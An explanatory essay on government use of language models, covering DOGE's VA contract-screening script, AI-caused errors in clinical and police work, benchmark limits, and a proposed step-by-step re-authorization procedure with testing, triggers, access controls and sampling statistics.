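US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% increase because it uses a larger 2024 total of about 2,130. Brookings also finds that the 2025 total is five times the 2023 figure. Only 1,818 of the uses were deployed or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

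Some of the growth only reflects better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425 mainly because the agency began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Other agencies still added about 1,000 uses.

Federal agencies' use of generative AI, which includes language models, has grown much faster than their use of other AI. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 32 generative uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024. Those agencies' other uses of AI rose 54% over the same period, from 539 to 828.

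These counts understate how far chat tools have spread. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report common uses, such as drafting documents, summarizing long reports and searching agency information, once for the whole agency. A chatbot that thousands of employees use every day can therefore take up only a few lines in an inventory. According to FedScoop, Eric Ueland of OMB said that in 2025 more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

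The shortcut is sensible because agencies could not list every memo that staff draft with AI. They must still list each high-impact use separately. But whether a chatbot use is high-impact depends on what an employee types, and the agency may never find out. Even among the deployed high-impact uses that agencies had identified, Brookings found that more than 85% of entries lacked some required risk information.

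Australian agencies publish statements about their use of AI, and the APS AI Tracker website uses a language model to compare successive versions. In February 2026, the disability services regulator replaced its statement that it used no AI with one disclosing Copilot Chat, an AI-enabled contact center and a plan for a language model to annotate complaints and incident reports, according to APS AI Tracker's *NDIS Quality and Safeguards Commission*.

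The Australian education department's statement that April made Copilot Chat available to all staff and dropped an earlier commitment to set up reviews of new uses (APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education*). The department reported that it now keeps a register of uses, so it may have finished some of that work. The UK publishes a transparency record for each tool, which helps more with judging one tool than with measuring growth.

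### A script for choosing contracts to cancel

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans, had at least 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, joined the review for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then run by Elon Musk, on March 17. He finished the first version of a script the next day, with help from AI. The VA already had a contract for some older OpenAI models, so he did not need to buy anything.

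ProPublica obtained the code, which worked as follows:

1. The script sent the model the first 10,000 characters of a contract, about 2,500 words.
2. The model extracted the contract number, the total value and other details.
3. The model then read the same opening pages again and decided whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it.

Lavingia's prompt told the model to spare work that directly supported patient care and to flag work that VA staff could do themselves. It did not define terms such as "core medical/benefits" or include any information about which contracts federal law requires.

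The model's output listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, a total of more than $37 billion, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Sorting the results by value would have revealed the problem immediately, and the correct figures were available in a public database.

In another case, the model found none of the details it was supposed to extract, but still classified the contract as administrative work and flagged it. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model also flagged several contracts for internet service. It flagged more than 500 contracts because its output rated the work as easy for VA staff to take over, though the department had a hiring freeze at the time.

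When Lavingia and his colleagues revised the prompt in response to errors, they addressed only cases in which the model had flagged too few contracts. This works like lowering the threshold for flagging a contract.

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica identified at least two dozen that the VA had since canceled, including one for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research, but this does not prove the script caused the cancellations. VA spokesman Pete Kasperowicz called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said VA employees, including contracting experts, examined each contract several times before any decision. Lavingia said staff had corrected the wrong values and added, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

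Human review helps if the reviewers have enough time and better information than the model. Before Lavingia arrived, VA staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel, and one email limited their response to 255 characters. It is unclear whether they had more time to review his list. Democrats on the Senate veterans' committee counted 655 canceled contracts and found errors in the department's own lists, according to ProPublica. The VA did not engage with an 18-month GAO audit of DOGE's data practices (Bracken, 2026, *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*). The federal inventory does not cover any of DOGE's tools. Much of what outsiders know about the script comes from its code, which Lavingia published himself.

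DOGE staff took a similar approach to National Endowment for the Humanities grants. They asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", referring to diversity, equity and inclusion, and told it to answer in under 120 characters (Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*). According to CBS News, they acknowledged that they had not examined the applications when choosing which grants to flag. The endowment ended more than 1,400 grants, says ACLS (2026), an association of scholarly societies that sued.

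In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the grant terminations unconstitutional. The government had argued that any sorting of grants by viewpoint was done by ChatGPT. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", PBS reported. An agency is therefore responsible for how it uses a chatbot's answers, even if no one approved the chatbot for that purpose.

### Office assistants in clinics and a police force

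The VA has also given its staff two general chat tools that they may use with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. It has also been testing Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a medical appointment and drafts the notes. The department classed the scribe as high-impact, so it had to test the tool before deployment, assess its effects and monitor it. It did not do the same for the chat tools, although staff were using them for similar work.

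The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) describes an application in which staff share prompts with one another. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and 6 for other purposes. These are only the prompts that staff chose to share, and the VA cannot measure how widely its staff use the chat tools for patient care.

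VA leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine and emphasized each user's responsibility. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can go into a patient's record. The argument about responsibility is better, since clinicians should check any draft before relying on it. But they should also check the scribe's drafts, and the VA did not consider that a reason to skip testing the scribe.

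The VA also has no way to tell which notes staff wrote with AI. Inspectors searched its patient safety reports, which number about 180,000 a year, and found no mention of AI. This is very weak evidence of safety, because the reporting form had no category for AI and staff might not have known when it contributed to an error.

Neither chat tool could search the web during the inspection, but the VA has since reported that Copilot Chat can, so the inspectors' description was out of date by the time they published it. The VA's health service agreed to develop rules for clinical use, including tests before deployment, by April 2027. That is 15 months after the inspectors first warned of a risk to patients.

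In Britain, a wrong answer from Copilot ended up in a police report. In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham recommended that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv get no tickets for a match at Aston Villa. A few days later, West Midlands Police gave the group a written report that mentioned a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

The chief constable told inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee told them the match came from a Copilot search (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). The Jewish Chronicle reported that the chief constable later accepted this and apologized, and that the force suspended its use of Copilot.

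The mistake did not cause the original ban, which the group had recommended eight days before it received the report. But the group's chair had planned to rely on the report when reconsidering the ban. The force had not put some of the report's material through its intelligence unit, an existing check that might have caught the mistake.

### A general model with one job

A general-purpose model can be deployed without an open chat window. The UK's Public Sector Fraud Authority, for example, uses an OpenAI model to draft lists of the ways people might defraud a government program. According to the agency's official transparency record, *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator*, the tool works from a defined set of documents, and qualified assessors review and amend its drafts.

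The software enforces much of this scope. Users can upload documents about a program but cannot edit the tool's prompts. The tool removes names, addresses and phone numbers before the text reaches the model, and its output describes types of fraudster instead of particular people. A caseworker could not easily use it to ask whether a claimant has a partner. To give the tool a different job, developers would have to rewrite the prompts, and a reviewer could notice that software change.

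A tool's underlying model can change even when its task is fixed. The authority approved the tool's privacy assessment in March 2025. By May 2026 the tool had 143 users and was running on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The authority lists no later assessment. It asks fraud experts to judge the drafts but does not publish the results. The risk is fairly low, because a bad draft mostly wastes an expert's time.

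### What a benchmark score leaves out

Agencies that adopt a general model usually have plenty of benchmark results but little evidence about their own task. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. Validation requires evidence for a stated use, and few benchmarks resemble administrative uses. A high score on medical exam questions is good evidence that a model knows medicine, but not that it will record everything important from a patient's appointment. Similarly, an IQ score did not show which children would fail to benefit from a regular classroom.

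Many benchmarks are also weak measures of what they are meant to test. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring problems in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers, and concluded that these problems undermined claims based on the results.

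Tests closer to the actual work give more useful numbers, but those numbers also need interpretation. The VA Office of Inspector General cites a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues in which a language model drafted clinical notes. About 1.5% of its sentences were hallucinations (invented content), and 44% of those might have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The model also left out 3.5% of the sentences that contained relevant clinical information.

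If errors occur independently at a rate of 1.5% per sentence, a 40-sentence note has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.985⁴⁰) of containing at least one invented sentence and about a 23% chance of containing a serious one. In practice, errors probably cluster in difficult notes, which would reduce both figures.

The error rate depends on the model, the prompt and the records, so a test result applies only to the combination tested. Each of the VA's 79 shared clinical prompts would need its own test.

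A strong overall score can also hide a weakness that matters for one job. Suppose a model ranks near the top overall and answers 60 of 100 questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge. If it guesses on 60% of the other 40, it will give 24 wrong answers and decline to answer 16.

Guessing does little harm on an exam that does not penalize wrong answers. But files in a benefits office often lack a payslip or a date, and a model that guesses the missing information could do more harm than one that answers fewer exam questions correctly but flags what is missing.

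### The case for general models

Supporters of general models can reply that narrow models transfer less well to new tasks. A narrow model is trained on the records of a few institutions and learns patterns specific to them, as the hip-fracture model learned how hospitals handled patients. A general model is trained on a very wide variety of text, so it depends less on the records of any one office.

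There is some evidence that general models can outperform specialized ones. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-4 with carefully designed prompts on nine sets of medical questions. It outperformed Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine. Current models are much more capable than either. But this was a benchmark result, so it is stronger evidence that medical knowledge transfers than that administrative judgment does. None of the government cases above includes a comparison with a narrow model.

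The argument about speed is stronger. A narrow model needs records of past outcomes to learn from and can take years to build, as DWP's fraud models did. An office with a general model can write a prompt, test it on old cases with known answers, and count the errors within days. If it finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1% (the rule of thumb is 3 divided by the number of cases). The office can rerun the same cases whenever the vendor changes the model or somebody edits the prompt.

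Testing a model against existing answers works only if those answers are reliable. An office that tested a model against Robodebt's debts would have given it a higher score for repeating the department's mistake. The office also has to take the time to run the test. Lavingia wrote his script in two days and could probably have checked a sample of its results in another two.

A quick test also cannot measure errors as rare as SAVE's. To show that a tool wrongly flags fewer than one person in 10,000, an office would need to run it on about 30,000 cases without a mistake.

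## How a re-authorization procedure could work, step by step

Office staff can test a new prompt within days, but usually nobody requires them to. A re-authorization procedure would require a test before a new use begins, and more evidence when a mistake could do more harm. Medical device regulation, computer security practice and recent guidance on AI agents each contain parts of such a procedure. Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, calls such tools "intermediate instruments" because they convert general principles into procedures that staff can follow.

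### A written scope and a list of triggers

The procedure starts with a page that states what the tool is for. If the housing office approved a language model to summarize case files, the page might read: "The model summarizes one claimant's file at a time for the caseworker handling the claim. It reads only housing-benefit files. It makes no predictions, and the caseworker checks the original documents before deciding. Staff may not use it to compare claimants or recommend a decision." The page would also list the model version, the prompt, what the software can do by itself, the person responsible and an end date.

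The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly authorizes medical devices for an intended use. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before changing a device significantly. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the manufacturer can instead ask FDA to approve specific changes in advance by listing them, explaining how it will make and test each one, and assessing the benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, provided the device keeps its intended use.

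The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices. One sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, and its plan covers retraining the model to reduce false alarms. The retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer must apply again before offering that ability, even though the retraining followed the plan. Another device helps doctors assess skin lesions. Its plan covers additional smartphones with suitable cameras, but not a version for patients to use on their own.

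FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that an approved plan still does not give blanket permission for new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. The limit on replacement would be awkward for offices that rent a language model, because the vendor decides when to replace it.

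An agency also needs a list of changes that start a review. Seven yes-or-no questions would cover most of them:

- Will the output inform a new decision?
- Will the tool process records about a new group of people?
- Will staff treat the output as evidence of something new?
- Will the tool use new records?
- Will something different happen to people as a result?
- Has the model or its prompt changed?
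- Can the software now do something it could not do before, such as send a letter?

The first five correspond to the five parts of scope. The last two resemble the technical triggers in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority for organizations that use AI agents. The framework also suggests a review when performance falls or legal requirements change. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026).

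Computer security officials have used triggers for much longer. Before a US federal agency runs an information system, a senior official reviews evidence about its security and signs an authorization to operate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes this process in its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). Under a newer variant, continuous authorization, officials review the risk at set intervals and may also review it after particular events, according to ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook* (2025).

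NIST once left agencies to decide which changes were "significant" enough to require a new authorization. When it proposed a definition in 2009, Walter Houser commented that many people had concluded that no change was significant, largely to avoid the process (OWASP's *NIST SP 800-37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009)). He also warned that a list of triggering events could lead agencies to delay useful upgrades. This is one person's account, but both risks are plausible. Triggers phrased as factual questions leave less room for avoidance than the word "significant", and people will answer them more honestly if a "yes" does not always lead to a long review.

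### Log it, test it or stop

The response should therefore depend on the change.

| Response | Typical change | What the office does |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | Clearer wording in a prompt, with the same task and the same consequences | Records the change and reruns a standard set of cases |
| Test it | A new model version, a new source of records or a similar new group of claimants | Keeps the old version until the new one passes |
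| Stop until approved | A new decision or outcome, a harsher consequence, or permission to change records | Waits for an independent approver |

IMDA similarly suggests a lighter review for prompt refinements, a full review for model updates and changes in an agent's autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for changes that affect high-stakes decisions. But a prompt change described as a refinement can give a language model a new task, so the office should first check whether the task is still the same.

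Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, scored each type of internal IT request to decide how much an AI agent could do on its own. The scores reflected how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent resolves 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It proposes solutions for another 30%, which an engineer must approve, and does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. A benefits office could use the same three criteria, although most decisions about someone's rent are harder to undo than a password reset.

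### Evidence, approval and an end date

Whoever proposes a new use should set the pass mark before the test, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. The FDA expects this of device manufacturers. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it must record the failure and leave the device unchanged. A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably have to apply again, and the FDA can seize devices or go to court.

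At least one company has updated diagnostic software this way. The software, Fibresolve, helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the original's accuracy targets on patients whose data the developers had not used for training. The developers also had to check that it was no worse for subgroups of patients. Such plans are still uncommon. Of 168 AI devices the FDA authorized in 2024, 28 had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

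Under FDA's method, an outside body approves the rules in advance, and the manufacturer applies them without waiting for permission each time. A benefits agency could copy this by having its auditor approve the test for new model versions once and letting the IT team run it whenever the vendor makes a change. If the tool will be used for a new decision or a harsher consequence, someone outside the team should approve the use itself. That person should not answer to the manager who wants the extension or share in its promised savings. Small offices could review one another's proposals.

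Every approval should also have an end date. In security, an official can replace the end date with a schedule of reviews, according to Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization*. That works when monitoring software supplies fresh evidence every day. A benefits office gets evidence only when people check files, so its approval should lapse unless someone has checked them.

Finally, the office needs a plan for stopping use of the tool. OMB requires US agencies to have one for high-impact AI that performs badly, and NIST guidance covers denying and rescinding a security authorization. FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for going back to an earlier version, and whether they will rerun old patient data on an updated model and make the new results available.

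A public office should also review its past decisions, because people may still be affected by them. If it logs the model version, the prompt, the claimant and the action that followed, it can list everyone affected by a fault on the day it finds one. It can then reconsider the most harmful decisions first, without waiting for people to appeal, and notify any other agency that received the results. Staff must also keep the skills to do the work by hand, which IMDA warns they may lose as agents take over routine tasks.

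| Step | Where people have tried it | What is mainly a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Written scope | Medical devices | A one-page limit on a tool that accepts any prompt |
| Triggers | Federal security authorizations | Reviews prompted by a harsher consequence |
| Graded response | FDA's change plans, Dayos's IT requests | Grading changes to decisions about benefits |
| Preset pass mark | Fibresolve's update | Pass marks for language models in welfare offices |
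| Independent approver | FDA, GAO's reviews of Secure Flight | Small offices that review each other |
| End date | Data-matching agreements, France's cameras | Renewal only after a fresh test |
| Correction of past decisions | Robodebt's refunds, after the harm | A plan written before launch |

### One language model, three uses

Suppose the housing office wants to start using its language model to summarize case files. A summary that omits a disability or invents a second job could mislead a caseworker. The approver therefore asks how many summaries contain an error serious enough to affect a decision. The number of files to check, *n*, depends on the expected error rate *p* and the margin *d* that the office will accept:

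*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For an expected rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02², or about 456 files. At ten minutes each, checking them takes 76 hours, about a week's work for two people.

If 5% of those summaries contain serious errors, the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. An office that wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5% can accept no more than 14 errors in the 456 files. The housing office sets that limit in advance and finds 11 errors, so the approver allows the use for two years.

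The sample must be random, and it may need extra files from small groups. If one claimant in ten uses an interpreter, only about 46 of the files will be theirs. Even with no errors in those 46, the true error rate for that group could be as high as 6%.

The office should also check whether the summaries include private details that the caseworker does not need. Google and Singaporean government agencies tested agents on tasks that included helping people apply for social assistance. IMDA reports that the agent put irrelevant personal information into the application in a significant number of cases.

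Six months later, a manager proposes that the model draft refusal letters. Another suggests having it read every file and rank claimants for review.

| Question | Drafting refusals | Ranking claimants |
|---|---|---|
| New decision? | Only if the model chooses the reason | Yes, whom to investigate |
| New group? | No | Yes, every claimant |
| New meaning? | Yes, why someone is not entitled | Yes, who is probably overpaid |
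| New records? | Yes, benefit rules and letter templates | Yes, all files instead of one at a time |
| New consequence? | Yes, a refusal with a deadline to appeal | Yes, an investigation |
| New model or prompt? | Yes, a new prompt | Yes, a new prompt |
| New ability to act? | Yes, it can write in the letter system | Yes, it can search across files |

Both proposals must wait for approval. For the letters, the approver requires a caseworker to decide the claim and record the reason first, so that the model only puts the decision into words. In a US federal agency, this condition could also affect which legal duties apply, because a model that chose the reason for a refusal would be much closer to counting as high-impact AI.

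The office then has the model draft letters for 300 past refusals that reviewers have confirmed were right. Other caseworkers check the facts, the legal grounds and the appeal deadline, and find no serious error. The true rate of serious errors is probably below 1%, since at 1% the chance of 300 letters without one would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

If the office sends 2,000 refusals a year, a 1% error rate would still mean 20 wrong letters, so it matters whether caseworkers catch mistakes. To test this, the office hides errors in 50 drafts, and caseworkers find 40 of them. At that rate, about 4 of the 20 wrong letters would reach claimants. IMDA suggests monitoring how often people reject or change an agent's work and how long they take to review it, because very few changes or very quick reviews can mean that they are approving the work without reading it.

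The letters could also do harm even if every sentence is accurate, because a fluent refusal may persuade someone not to appeal a wrong decision. The approver therefore allows the use for one year and asks the office to track appeals and recheck a random sample of refusals.

The ranking needs a different test, because a correct summary does not show that someone has been overpaid. The office runs the model silently on its 10,000 claimants, and caseworkers investigate the 400 it ranks highest. They find 60 overpayments, or 15%. Investigating 400 people chosen at random would find about 12, so the manager reports that the model finds five times as many overpayments as random selection.

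But the office already finds 150 overpayments in 400 files using its existing score. The approver refuses to authorize a switch to the language model because it would mean finding 90 fewer overpayments and investigating 90 more people who had not been overpaid.

The manager could reply that the model finds people whom the score misses. The office can test this narrower proposal on the 9,600 files the score left closed. Random checks found overpayments in about 1.6% of those files, so the model's picks from them would need a clearly higher rate. The office should also rerun the ranking with only the claimants' names changed, and again without tips from neighbors. If the order changes much, the model is responding to information that has little to do with whether the office is paying someone the right amount. Running identical files twice would show whether the order is stable.

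### Limits in the software

An agent could begin ranking claimants without anyone submitting a proposal, so the software should enforce as much of the approved scope as possible. IMDA recommends relying on access controls rather than instructions in a prompt. Access controls keep a model from using a blocked tool even if it doesn't follow its instructions.

The housing office could give its summarizing agent its own account. The account would give access only to the file a caseworker is working on, would not allow the agent to change records or send messages, and would expire when the approval ends. An administrator could connect the agent to the letter system only by entering the number of an approval that allows it. IMDA similarly recommends permissions that are narrow, limited in time and no broader than those of the person who grants them.

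Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, has built a similar system for its own payroll. Each month, the head of human resources issues a credential that specifies which employees' records the agent can use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total payment. The system blocks and logs anything outside those terms. Each credential covers one payroll cycle, so the next month's payments need a new one.

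A log should record each request, the model version, the files used, the output and the action that followed. Staff should not be able to delete entries. Some alerts are simple, such as one triggered by an attempt to open a second claimant's file. IMDA also advises blocking an agent by default if it tries a new kind of action that no approval policy covers.

Detecting an unapproved request by its meaning is harder. Suppose staff make 20,000 requests a month, of which 20 ask the model to compare or judge claimants. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce 18 correct alerts and about 200 false ones. That is acceptable if an alert only leads someone to read the log, but disciplining staff because of an alert alone would be unfair.

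The office should also test whether people can get around the limits it sets. Knovel, a consultancy in Singapore, did this for the property company City Developments. Its testers logged in to seven accounts with different access rights and asked indirect questions about business areas each account was not allowed to see. Housing staff could likewise try to get the summarizing agent to produce a ranking.

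Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has widened access to AI coding agents in stages. In October 2025 it gave them to its own employees, for use on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It built central logging and further controls before beginning to extend access to developers in other agencies. The rollout covered only one kind of task, so it shows how to expand access gradually but not how to approve a tool for a new kind of decision about the public.

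Access controls cannot detect a new use that comes from an instruction to staff. If a manager tells staff to suspend payment whenever a summary mentions inconsistent earnings, the agent's requests will look the same as before. To catch this, an auditor could pick 20 recent suspensions at random every few months and ask each caseworker what they relied on.

### Delay, avoidance and rare harms

Reviews take time, and the delay can harm people. The *cATO Playbook* from Rise8, a software company that works with government, argues that slow security approvals do immense harm to citizens and soldiers. Secure Flight's long wait also left a known security gap. Continuous authorization works well for updates within an approved use, but it can't replace a review of a new use, because months of data about a tool's summaries contain no evidence about its rankings.

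An agency can limit the delay by giving the approver a deadline, perhaps 20 working days, and publishing the cases that miss it. A missed deadline should not count as approval, because an understaffed approver would then approve uses it had not reviewed. In an emergency, the approver could allow a use for a few weeks if the office can reverse every action it takes with the tool.

Another objection is that reviews turn into paperwork, as many data-matching approvals did. This is less likely if the approver must look at results. A spreadsheet of 456 checked files is harder to fake than a paragraph about expected benefits, and quicker to read than a long assessment.

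Officials may also waive requirements. US agencies must publish a summary of their waivers, and they should do the same for decisions that a change needs no review, since agencies have more often relabeled a use than waived a requirement. An outsider could regrade a random tenth of the "log it" entries each year. Even when an agency waives a test, it should keep the log, because it needs the log to find the people it must compensate.

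Staff who find the official tool slow or restrictive may paste files into a chatbot on their own phones, where the office has no log. Banning this is necessary but probably not enough. A better response is to make the approved tool easy to use and to answer small requests quickly. GovTech found its first controls for connecting agents to outside tools cumbersome and replaced them with a simpler setup. This was sensible, though GovTech did not measure whether it kept anyone from using unapproved tools.

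Sampling can miss rare errors, whatever the procedure. If one letter in 5,000 contains a disastrous error, a test of 456 letters has only a 9% chance of including one. Testers can improve the odds by adding cases they expect to be difficult, such as files that mix two people's records. After launch, the office has to rely on appeals and incident reports, and the reporting form needs a box for errors involving AI. An office that sends 2,000 refusals a year would meet such an error about once every two and a half years and might think it a fluke. If 50 such offices used the same tool and pooled their reports, they would see about 20 a year.
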